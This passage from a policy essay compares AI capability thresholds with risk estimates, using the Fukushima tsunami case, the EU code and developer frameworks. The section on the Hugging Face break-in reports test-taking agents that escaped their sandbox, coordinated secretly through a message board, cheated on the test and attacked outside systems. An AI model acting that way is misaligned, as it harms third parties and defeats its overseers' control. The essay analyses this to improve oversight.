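so a developer that needs 95 percent confidence could not treat the model as below the threshold. An estimate that can raise the floor would help only if it did not rest on the same verdict, as Anthropic's February estimate did.

Verdicts about capability thresholds are usually easier to correct than risk estimates. METR could challenge "not yet by a factor of 2" because the threshold referred to something measurable, even if the measurement was rough. It had no comparable way to check whether a catastrophic risk was "low".

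A rule that lets developers remove safeguards based on a risk estimate should therefore specify which figure to compare with the limit and the minimum uncertainty that analysts must assume. For example, it could use the mean and require a 90 percent range that extends at least a factor of 20 in each direction, until the developer has evidence that its narrower ranges are reliable. The median would then have to be below about 1.9 in 100,000 to meet the limit. Model A's original estimate of 2 in 100,000 would narrowly fail, so the extra safeguards would stay in place.

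## Risks that arrive below every threshold

When a model crosses a capability threshold, someone looks at it again. A model that stays below may get no further attention, so a high risk can go unnoticed because nobody has estimated it. Model B could be missed this way, because it stays below the threshold even though its risk is three times the limit.

### Five ways past a threshold

A developer sets thresholds only for the harms it chooses to track. Mass manipulation is not among the three areas in OpenAI's framework, and Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that the company no longer treats it as a critical risk. The framework therefore has no threshold for a model's ability to swing an election by arguing privately with millions of voters.

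Several moderate abilities can also combine into a dangerous one. Suppose a model is fairly good at both finding software flaws and tricking people into revealing passwords. It may fall short of the hacking threshold, yet a criminal who uses both abilities could break into companies that would have withstood either one. METR similarly warned that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it.

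Very wide use can turn a tiny risk per conversation into a large total. If one conversation in 100 million leads to a death, a model with a billion conversations a day causes ten deaths a day. A test of 10,000 conversations would have a 99.99 percent chance of including no such conversation. A risk limit for mass-casualty events would not cover this harm either, because no single event is large.

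Customers may connect a model to new tools after testing ends. A model that could describe a fraud but not commit one during testing may be able to commit one once a customer gives it access to a payment system. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and the systems around them. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, it acknowledged that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. It gave this uncertainty as one reason for adding safeguards and releasing the model in phases, even though the model was below the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

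Finally, safeguards can fail. Suppose the developer of Model B had kept it on its own servers, where it attracted one serious attempt a year and the filters failed 10 percent of the time. With the same 0.0002 chance that the model's help leads to disaster, the yearly risk would be

1 × 0.1 × 0.0002 = 2 in 100,000

which is a fifth of the limit. If thieves then published the weights, the inputs would become those of the downloadable Model B, and the risk would rise fifteenfold to 3 in 10,000. The threshold verdict would stay the same, because the model is no more capable than before.

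Analysts can catch the first three problems in an estimate made before release if they think of them. New tools and safeguard failures often appear later, so catching those requires reassessing the risk after release.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to cheat on the test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. The agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data, but OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

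Two models took part in the break-in. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained this research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role. Astra was not involved, though a different research model from the same family later gained control of some of OpenAI's internal systems.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyberattacks, not Critical. According to the *GPT-5.6 system card*, the model could find flaws and pieces of an attack, but in testing it could not carry out a complete attack on its own. OpenAI's description of the research model does not include a rating, but on September 1 OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so it had not given the research model that rating either.

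#### Was the research model really below Critical?

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes several specialists who thought the models had probably crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether they had, but its technical report concludes that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". That is very close to the part of the Critical definition about new attacks on hardened targets.

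The part about zero-days is harder to apply because it requires the model's attacks to cover flaws "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the break-in might not have demonstrated the most severe kind, but he still thought a plain reading put the models over the threshold.

OpenAI's definitions refer to what "the model" can do, but many agents working together may be able to do more than one agent alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Together they reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a lot of time. An evaluator who tests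 agents one at a time could therefore correctly find that a model is below Critical, even though hundreds of copies working together are above it.

The incident is good evidence that models not rated Critical can do real damage, but weaker evidence that models lacking Critical ability can do so. It doesn't show harm below every threshold, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already crossed the High threshold. The damage also fell far short of what OpenAI defines as severe harm.

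#### What the High rating left uncovered

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards against the risks of deployment once a model reaches High, but it requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during development only once a model reaches Critical. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, and it had turned off some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full ability. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses in its public products.

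Nolan reports a dispute over whether the framework already required more protections. When a company uses a model rated High heavily for its own research, it is supposed to have protections against deceptive or unpredictable behaviour. In February, OpenAI had argued that this applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods. Critics replied in July that the models in the break-in clearly could work this way, since they had reportedly operated on their own for days.

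On August 18, OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had begun to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a level well below Critical. By November the company was monitoring every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Monitoring therefore depends more on what a model can access than on its test score.

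### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan met its safety standard for tsunamis while a calculation by its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), suggested that it was in danger. The standard was the height of the largest tsunami the plant had to withstand. In 2002 TEPCO set this height at about 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and adapted the plant to meet it.

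In the same year, a government panel of earthquake researchers warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including the waters off Fukushima, where historical records showed no such earthquake. The panel estimated the 30-year probability at about 20 percent for the whole zone and about 6 percent for any particular part.

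In 2006 the nuclear regulator told all operators to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines. As part of this work, TEPCO calculated in 2008 that if an earthquake like one that struck farther north in 1896 occurred off Fukushima, the water could reach 15.7 metres above a reference level. Four of the six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above that level.

A wave height is not a risk estimate, but TEPCO could have made a rough one from the panel's figures. A probability of 6 percent in 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had a provisional target of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core. The risk would exceed the target if more than

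(1/10,000) ÷ (1/500) = 1 in 20

of these earthquakes led to core damage. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission found in 2012 that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The true proportion was therefore probably well above 1 in 20.

#### Why TEPCO sent the estimate for further study

Senior managers heard the result in June 2008 and decided at the end of July to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter. The government's investigation committee interviewed them and recorded their reasons. They regarded the calculation as hypothetical because it moved an earthquake to a new location without specific evidence that it could happen there. The society's accepted method did not include such an earthquake off Fukushima. A sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen, take about four years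 to build, and might direct more water towards neighbouring towns. TEPCO planned to improve its defences if the society changed its method.

The society had not finished when the tsunami struck on March 11, 2011. TEPCO had told the regulator about the 15.7-metre figure only four days earlier. Water rose as high as 15.5 metres around the four lower reactors and disabled most of the emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

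Some of TEPCO's doubts were reasonable, since the government panel had itself expressed fairly low confidence in the earthquake's location and probability. But even if TEPCO had given the panel only a one in four chance of being right, and assumed no risk otherwise, the estimate would still have exceeded the target if one in five of these earthquakes led to core damage.

A wall might not have prevented the disaster. The 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one in the 2008 calculation, so the close match in height is partly a coincidence. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, because a wall designed from that calculation would probably not have kept the water out. Other responses were possible, however. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report criticised TEPCO for taking no interim measures and the regulator for not requiring prompt action.

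The owner of another plant, Tokai No. 2, took a cheaper precaution. After the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007, the company raised a wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Water still got into one section where the work was unfinished, but enough pumps survived to keep two of the three emergency generators running.

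At Fukushima, the review of all plants had produced a warning even though the plant met its standard. But no rule specified what TEPCO had to do if a calculated tsunami height exceeded the design height. By waiting for the society to revise its method, TEPCO in effect decided that the estimate would count only after the threshold had changed, so the estimate couldn't be used to correct the threshold.

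### Which rules can catch Model B

| Rule | Model B | Fukushima in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor that ignores estimates | Ordinary safeguards | No change, because the plant meets its design height |
| Floor that an estimate can raise | Extra safeguards, if someone estimates the risk | Better flood protection |
| Pure trigger | Ordinary safeguards, because the analysis never starts | TEPCO has no reason to make the calculation |
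| Adjustment that can only relax | Ordinary safeguards | No change |
| Adjustment that can tighten | Extra safeguards, if someone estimates the risk | Better flood protection |

TEPCO's policy was closest to the first row. The rules that could have changed the outcome let an estimate add requirements, but they work only if someone makes an estimate for a model or plant that has passed its test. At Fukushima, the regulator's review met that condition. In AI, the European Commission can tighten requirements for a model below the computation threshold by designating it, but this power does not ensure that anyone will discover the danger.

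The standard of evidence matters too. Under a rule that requires near-certainty before adding safeguards, Model B would get no additional safeguards. Fukushima probably wouldn't have either, because experts disagreed about whether the earthquake was possible.

### What it costs to look below the threshold

In the example of 100 models, 65 are below the threshold, and 2 of those are dangerous. A developer or regulator could estimate the risk of all 65, pick some for analysis, or wait for incidents. Suppose that a full estimate again catches 70 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. Suppose also that 20 of the 65 models have an unusually wide reach, because anyone can download them or because they have a huge number of users or many connected tools. On average, these 20 include 1.5 of the 2 dangerous models. Suppose too that a third of the dangerous models and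 5 percent of the safe ones cause a minor incident before any serious harm, and that each incident leads to a full estimate.

| Remedy | Full estimates | Dangers caught (of 2) | Added false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate every model | 65 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| Random sample of 20 | 20 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| The 20 with the widest reach | 20 | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| Only after an incident | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

This comparison uses the earlier invented figures of 30 million dollars a year for needless safeguards and 300 million for the expected loss from a missed danger. If a full estimate costs 1 million dollars, estimating every model costs about 180 million for each danger caught, nearly three quarters of it from false alarms. That is still worthwhile, since each danger caught saves 300 million. But if a full estimate costs 10 million, the cost per danger caught rises to about 600 million, and only the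 last two remedies save more than they cost. The choice therefore depends on how much a reasonable estimate costs to produce.

False alarms also do harm that is hard to measure in money. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Applying the same checks to many weaker models could hold back defenders who pose no danger.

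#### Scheduled estimates

One way to reduce the work is to make a rough estimate for every model and a full estimate only if the rough one is within, say, a factor of ten of the limit. The rough estimate is the likely number of attempts multiplied by the chance that safeguards fail and the chance of disaster, which takes little time to calculate. This would be enough to show that Model B needs a closer look.

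OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already allows risk assessment to continue after release and draw on monitoring of how people use the model. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and must revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. The revision requirement addresses the problem of tools added after testing, but a schedule limited to the most capable models would miss a weaker model with a very wide reach.

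If a developer estimates risk every six months, a danger that is equally likely to arise at any time will go unexamined for three months on average. Halving the interval halves the delay but doubles the number of estimates. Less work is needed if the developer keeps the longer interval and adds an immediate review whenever it connects a model to an important new tool or greatly widens access.

#### Choosing which models to sample

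In the table, choosing models by reach catches more than twice as many dangers as random sampling, with the same number of estimates and about as many false alarms. A developer can find out who has access to a model, how many people use it and what tools it connects to without running dangerous-capability tests.

Test scores could also help if developers reported how far below the threshold a model was. OpenAI's first framework had Low and Medium levels under High, but the second dropped them. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that the lower levels helped people think about how dangerous different models were. Almost every model might now be at least Medium, which would make that label a poor trigger for safeguards, but a finer scale below High could still show which models deserve a closer look.

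#### Incidents that reopen a verdict

Waiting for incidents is the least burdensome remedy in the table because an incident is strong evidence that something is wrong. But it catches only a quarter of the dangerous models, and it can't prevent a disaster that is itself the first incident. It also works only if the right people hear about the problem.

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting unauthorised internet access. On June 27 an alert led staff to a test in which agents were probing the network, but the staff advised against stopping it as unnecessary. On July 5 investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)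 that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

A rule could require that any such report go to the people responsible for the threshold verdict, who must then confirm or withdraw the verdict in writing. After the break-in, OpenAI (2026) promised to review the matter under its Preparedness Framework, but a review after the May warning would have been more useful. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

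Investigators can also learn more from an incident if they know how often similar behaviour has occurred. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside investigators be able to search training data for similar cases. A single escape in millions of training runs would suggest a different risk from escapes that had been growing more common for weeks. During the research model's training, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent.

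None of these remedies will reliably catch a harm nobody has thought of. Estimates cover only the scenarios analysts list, and choosing models by reach finds mainly the dangers that come from reach. A regulator that can carry out 20 full estimates might therefore choose 16 models by reach and 4 at random, and ask the analysts assessing those 4 to start without the usual list of harms. With the figures above, this would reduce the average number of dangers caught from 1.05 to about 0.9, which seems acceptable for a chance of finding something new.

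## Who settles a disagreement, and what applies until then

When an analyst finds a high risk in a model below the threshold, someone still has to act on the finding, and the developer may dispute it for months. A precedence rule therefore needs terms for the dispute as well as for the outcome:

- the default, meaning the requirements that apply while the two judgements conflict;
- the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive;
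- the standard of evidence, such as 95 percent confidence that the risk is under the limit;
- the person or body that decides;
- a deadline for the decision;
- a written record of the decision and the reasons for it.

The choice of default can change the expected cost of a dispute by millions of dollars. Suppose a model with Model B's risk is already on the market but runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can still add safeguards. A new estimate puts the risk at 3 in 10,000 a year, and the dispute over it takes 30 days. As before, assume invented sums of a trillion dollars for the harm from a mass-casualty event and 30 million dollars a year for safeguards that would remove the risk. If the estimate is right, waiting without the safeguards costs about 25 million dollars in expected harm, while adding them for 30 days costs about 2.5 million. If the risk is negligible when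 the estimate is wrong, the cautious default of adding safeguards is cheaper whenever the estimate has more than a 10 percent chance of being right.

Without a deadline, the side that the default favours has little reason to finish resolving the disagreement. TEPCO was still waiting for the engineers' study when the tsunami struck, more than two and a half years after asking for it.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets a clear burden of proof for its biological weapons threshold. It names three models whose developers had taken precautions because the models might have crossed a similar threshold. The developer presumes that any model with comparable scores on biological tests has crossed the template's threshold. That presumption stands until later evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise.

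### The acceptance decision in the EU's code of practice

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the objectives reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's powers to demand information and recall models were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

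The decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable falls under Commitment 4, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints in the official English wording. It has four steps:

1. For each systemic risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and "may additionally incorporate" risk estimates.
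2. The developer explains in its framework how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
3. It applies these criteria with a safety margin.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

The developer doesn't have to include risk estimates in the tiers, but Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk it has identified, and to take the results into account when it decides. The estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate".

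Commitment 4 does not establish which judgement prevails. Someone who favours a floor could cite Measure 1.1, which requires the framework to describe the safeguards a developer "would need to implement once each systemic risk tier is reached". Someone who favours the estimate could answer that the final decision is whether the risk is acceptable, and that reaching a tier is only one consideration. Both readings are reasonable, so the developer in effect writes its own precedence rule in step 2.

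The wording gives a developer less discretion over Model B than over Model A. The developer must estimate Model B's risk even though the model is below the threshold, and would struggle to justify calling a risk three times its own limit "acceptable". That seems to rule out both a floor that ignores estimates and a trigger rule under which the analysis never starts. For Model A, the developer could choose either a floor or an adjustment rule. But a developer with no numerical limit could rate Model B's risk "moderate", declare moderate risks acceptable and have no conflict to resolve.

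The safety margin could also decide Model A's case. It must allow for weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and the chance that someone will bypass or disable the safeguards. The code does not specify how large the margin must be. Model A would be within the limit with a margin of a factor of three, but not with a factor of ten.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk. It argues that fixing the criteria beforehand stops them from adjusting that level just before a release, but the code only partly prevents this. A developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, but can update the framework later if it records how and why. The code does not make clear whether the two-week limit also covers updates. If it does, it would have ruled out a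 change like the one Anthropic made eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4.

Measure 8.1 does more to separate the people involved. Under the arrangement it treats as sufficient, a board committee oversees the process, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks. Another executive, who must not run either, monitors their work and assesses the risks. But the measure doesn't specify which of them decides whether the risks are acceptable.

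### OpenAI's tiers and residual risk

OpenAI wrote its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. It works alongside the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI applied to GPT-6 Astra. The Frontier Governance Framework has three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI has not yet defined tiers for it and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand.

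OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as incorporating "risk estimates and other suitable metrics", but the tier definitions list only abilities. More generally, it estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable" using tiers that describe what a model can do. An estimate made this way cannot contradict the threshold result, because the two are much the same judgement. A model like Model B would get a low tier, and its wide access would count only if OpenAI considered it separately.

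That could happen at the next stage, when OpenAI assesses the residual risk. It considers the scale and probability of harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the residual risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI will not release the model until further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For models above the threshold, this is a trigger rule because the later assessment decides. It could also catch Model B, but OpenAI gives no numerical limit that would oblige it to act.

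OpenAI uses "holistic judgment", based on "the totality of available evidence", to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. That does not settle what happens when a model has crossed a threshold but its residual risk is low. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. It presents this as an example of past caution, so it isn't clearly a promise to do the same next time.

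The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for the EU. The framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of release decisions.

### Anthropic's sign-off

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company's experts draft a risk report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. Afterwards they send the report and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

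The board and the trust must approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major part in the case for going ahead. An argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from competitors' models therefore needs four approvals, while an argument that a model above the threshold is safe in absolute terms needs two. The extra approvals make sense because a company could use the argument about competitors to excuse almost any risk. But Model A's developer would be arguing that its model is safe in absolute terms, so the board would not see the case until after the decision.

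The report must cover both whether models have crossed the thresholds and how much risk remains. Anthropic has no rule for when these two findings conflict. Instead, the report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, so a large enough benefit could outweigh a high risk estimate as well as a crossed threshold.

Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a model that it concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the two executives have normally approved the report, so reviewers can criticise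 the decision but cannot prevent it.

The first condition also makes the requirement for outside review depend on the verdict that most needs checking. Anthropic's verdict in August was "not yet", so this part of the policy did not require the review in which METR questioned that verdict. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

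By November it was unclear whether the verdict applied to a current model or to expected progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two Anthropic documents dated one day apart. The first, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, put the model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the second, a securities filing, the company stated that it had met the threshold. Zinner argues that both can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about expected progress. But review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the threshold, and the policy does not specify whether any current model counts as having crossed it when the company has met it on expected progress.

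The three documents also differ in the evidence, timing and records they require.

| | EU code | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for going ahead | A detailed justification, with an "appropriate" safety margin | Residual risk within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate" margins | An explanation of why the benefits justify the risks |
| Time limits | A report to the EU's AI Office by the release date, or up to 15 working days later if the developer sends an interim version | Publication of changes to the framework within 30 days | A request for outside comments within 30 days |
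| Written record | The justification, the conditions under which it would fail, and how the developer reached the decision | The justification and the conditions under which it would fail | An unredacted report for at least 200 employees, and a redacted one for the public |

None of these time limits applies to the disagreement. This may not matter much before release, because a developer that can't resolve the conflict can't go ahead under the EU code. It matters more after release, because the model may stay on sale while the developer updates its report, which it should do within "a reasonable amount of time" if new evidence undermines the justification.

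### The scores of twelve frameworks

Vague limits are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each framework a percentage on each criterion, supported by quotations, and weights the results to get an overall score. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

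All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The researchers also found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, although Anthropic scored 75 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

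A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent overall. It would score 75 percent on governance, which covers who decides and who checks, but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk. The researchers suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from older industries, while risk analysis may need methods that don't exist yet. If so, a developer could name a decision-maker and set a deadline now, even if it cannot yet defend a numerical limit.

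These scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. The scoring involves judgement, and one of the researchers also helped write the risk management proposal that the criteria are based on. The scores predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

### The case for discretion and the case for fixed rules

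Anthropic has the most direct experience of problems with fixed rules. Its first policy required a round of tests every three months. In 2024 it admitted finishing one round three days late, but reported that the delay let staff draw out the models' abilities better. It had also replaced some test tasks named in the policy with ones it considered stronger, which might have broken the rules. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and lengthened the interval to six months.

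The same policy had asked for a sixfold buffer, measured in training computation, between tested models and the threshold. Anthropic could not predict the buffer confidently, so it relied on rough estimates in one area and later dropped the figure. In version 3.0, Anthropic objects to fixed lists of tests as well as fixed lists of safeguards, because nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A decision-maker with discretion can use a better test as soon as it exists and respond to a danger that the rule's drafters did not foresee.

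But the three-day delay is also evidence for fixed rules. Anthropic could report the breach only because the policy contained a number. If the policy had called for tests "within a reasonable time", nobody could have established that the company was late, or by how much. The more important argument for fixed rules is that a developer that sets them before it has a model to release does not yet know which result will cost it money, as it would if it decided afterwards.

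California law may give developers a bad incentive to write vague rules. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and a violation of a precise rule is easier to prove than a violation of a vague one. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to write "as appropriate" instead of a precise rule.

Discretion helps most in weighing evidence and least in deciding what happens during a dispute. A developer can't know which test will be best in a year, but it can decide now that safeguards stay on until someone settles the dispute. At Davis-Besse, the nuclear regulator's staff had plenty of expert judgement but didn't clearly understand who had to prove what.

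### A sample rule

The following rule sets the procedure but leaves the weighing of evidence to judgement. It assumes the regulator's limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty event.

1. The developer must estimate the risk of every model before release, including models below the threshold. If the threshold verdict and the estimate disagree, the stricter requirements apply until there is a decision.
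2. To drop a safeguard, the developer must show that the mean risk would stay under the limit without it. The 90 percent range must extend at least a factor of 20 in each direction. Security for the model's weights and monitoring of its use stay in any case.
3. To require more safeguards, a central estimate above the limit is enough.
4. An executive who does not run research or products makes the decision. Dropping a safeguard also needs the consent of an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the developer.
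5. The decision is due within 30 days. If it is late, the stricter requirements stay, and the developer must inform its board and the regulator.
6. The developer must keep every version of the estimate, and send the regulator the decision, the reasons, any dissent and the conditions under which the decision lapses. Changes to the threshold, the limit or this rule do not apply to a model already in testing.

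In the terms used earlier, this is a floor that an estimate can raise and that can be relaxed only within bounds. The permanent safeguards serve the same purpose as the output floor in banking, and the separate conditions for relaxation resemble those in the American nuclear guide.

#### Model A

Model A has crossed the threshold, so it starts with the full safeguards. Suppose its planned release already includes monitoring and security for its weights, and its developer asks to drop the other safeguards. The request narrowly fails, as it did under the same test earlier, because the mean is roughly 1.05 in 10,000.

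The developer then offers to keep one of the extra safeguards, a second check on each customer, which it believes would cut the risk by a tenth. That would lower the mean to about 9.4 in 100,000, just under the limit. But a cut of less than about 5 percent would leave the model above the limit, and nobody can measure the effect that precisely. The executive and the reviewer have to judge whether the developer's figure is credible. They could reasonably refuse the offer, or ask for another safeguard to allow for error.

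Thirty days may be too short for this. METR had 11 weeks of access for its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration. If Model A's review took that long, the safeguards would cost about 6 million dollars, at 30 million a year. That money would be wasted if the safeguards turned out to be unnecessary, but the developer can reduce the cost by applying before the planned release date.

#### Model B

Model B's central estimate is above the limit, so the third clause requires more protection. In practice, the developer would probably have to keep the weights private until there is a decision.

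Suppose the developer responds with the more favorable assumptions described earlier, which reduce the estimate to 0.98 in 10,000. The model would now pass under a simple limit. But under this rule, a developer asking to drop a safeguard has to use the mean, which is about 5 in 10,000, so the request fails by a wide margin.

However, if the developer's first recorded estimate had been 0.98 in 10,000, there would have been no disagreement and Model B would have gone ahead with ordinary safeguards. The rule therefore gives the developer a reason not to record a high number. Keeping every version helps only if rough drafts and spreadsheets count as versions. The regulator could instead have an outside analyst make the first estimate for any model with a very wide reach, which would cost more but leave the developer less control over the starting figure.

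The rule also does not specify who chooses the outside reviewer. A developer free to choose could pick one who rarely refuses. Anthropic's trust has to approve the company's reviewers, which is some protection. A regulator could go further by assigning reviewers from a list.
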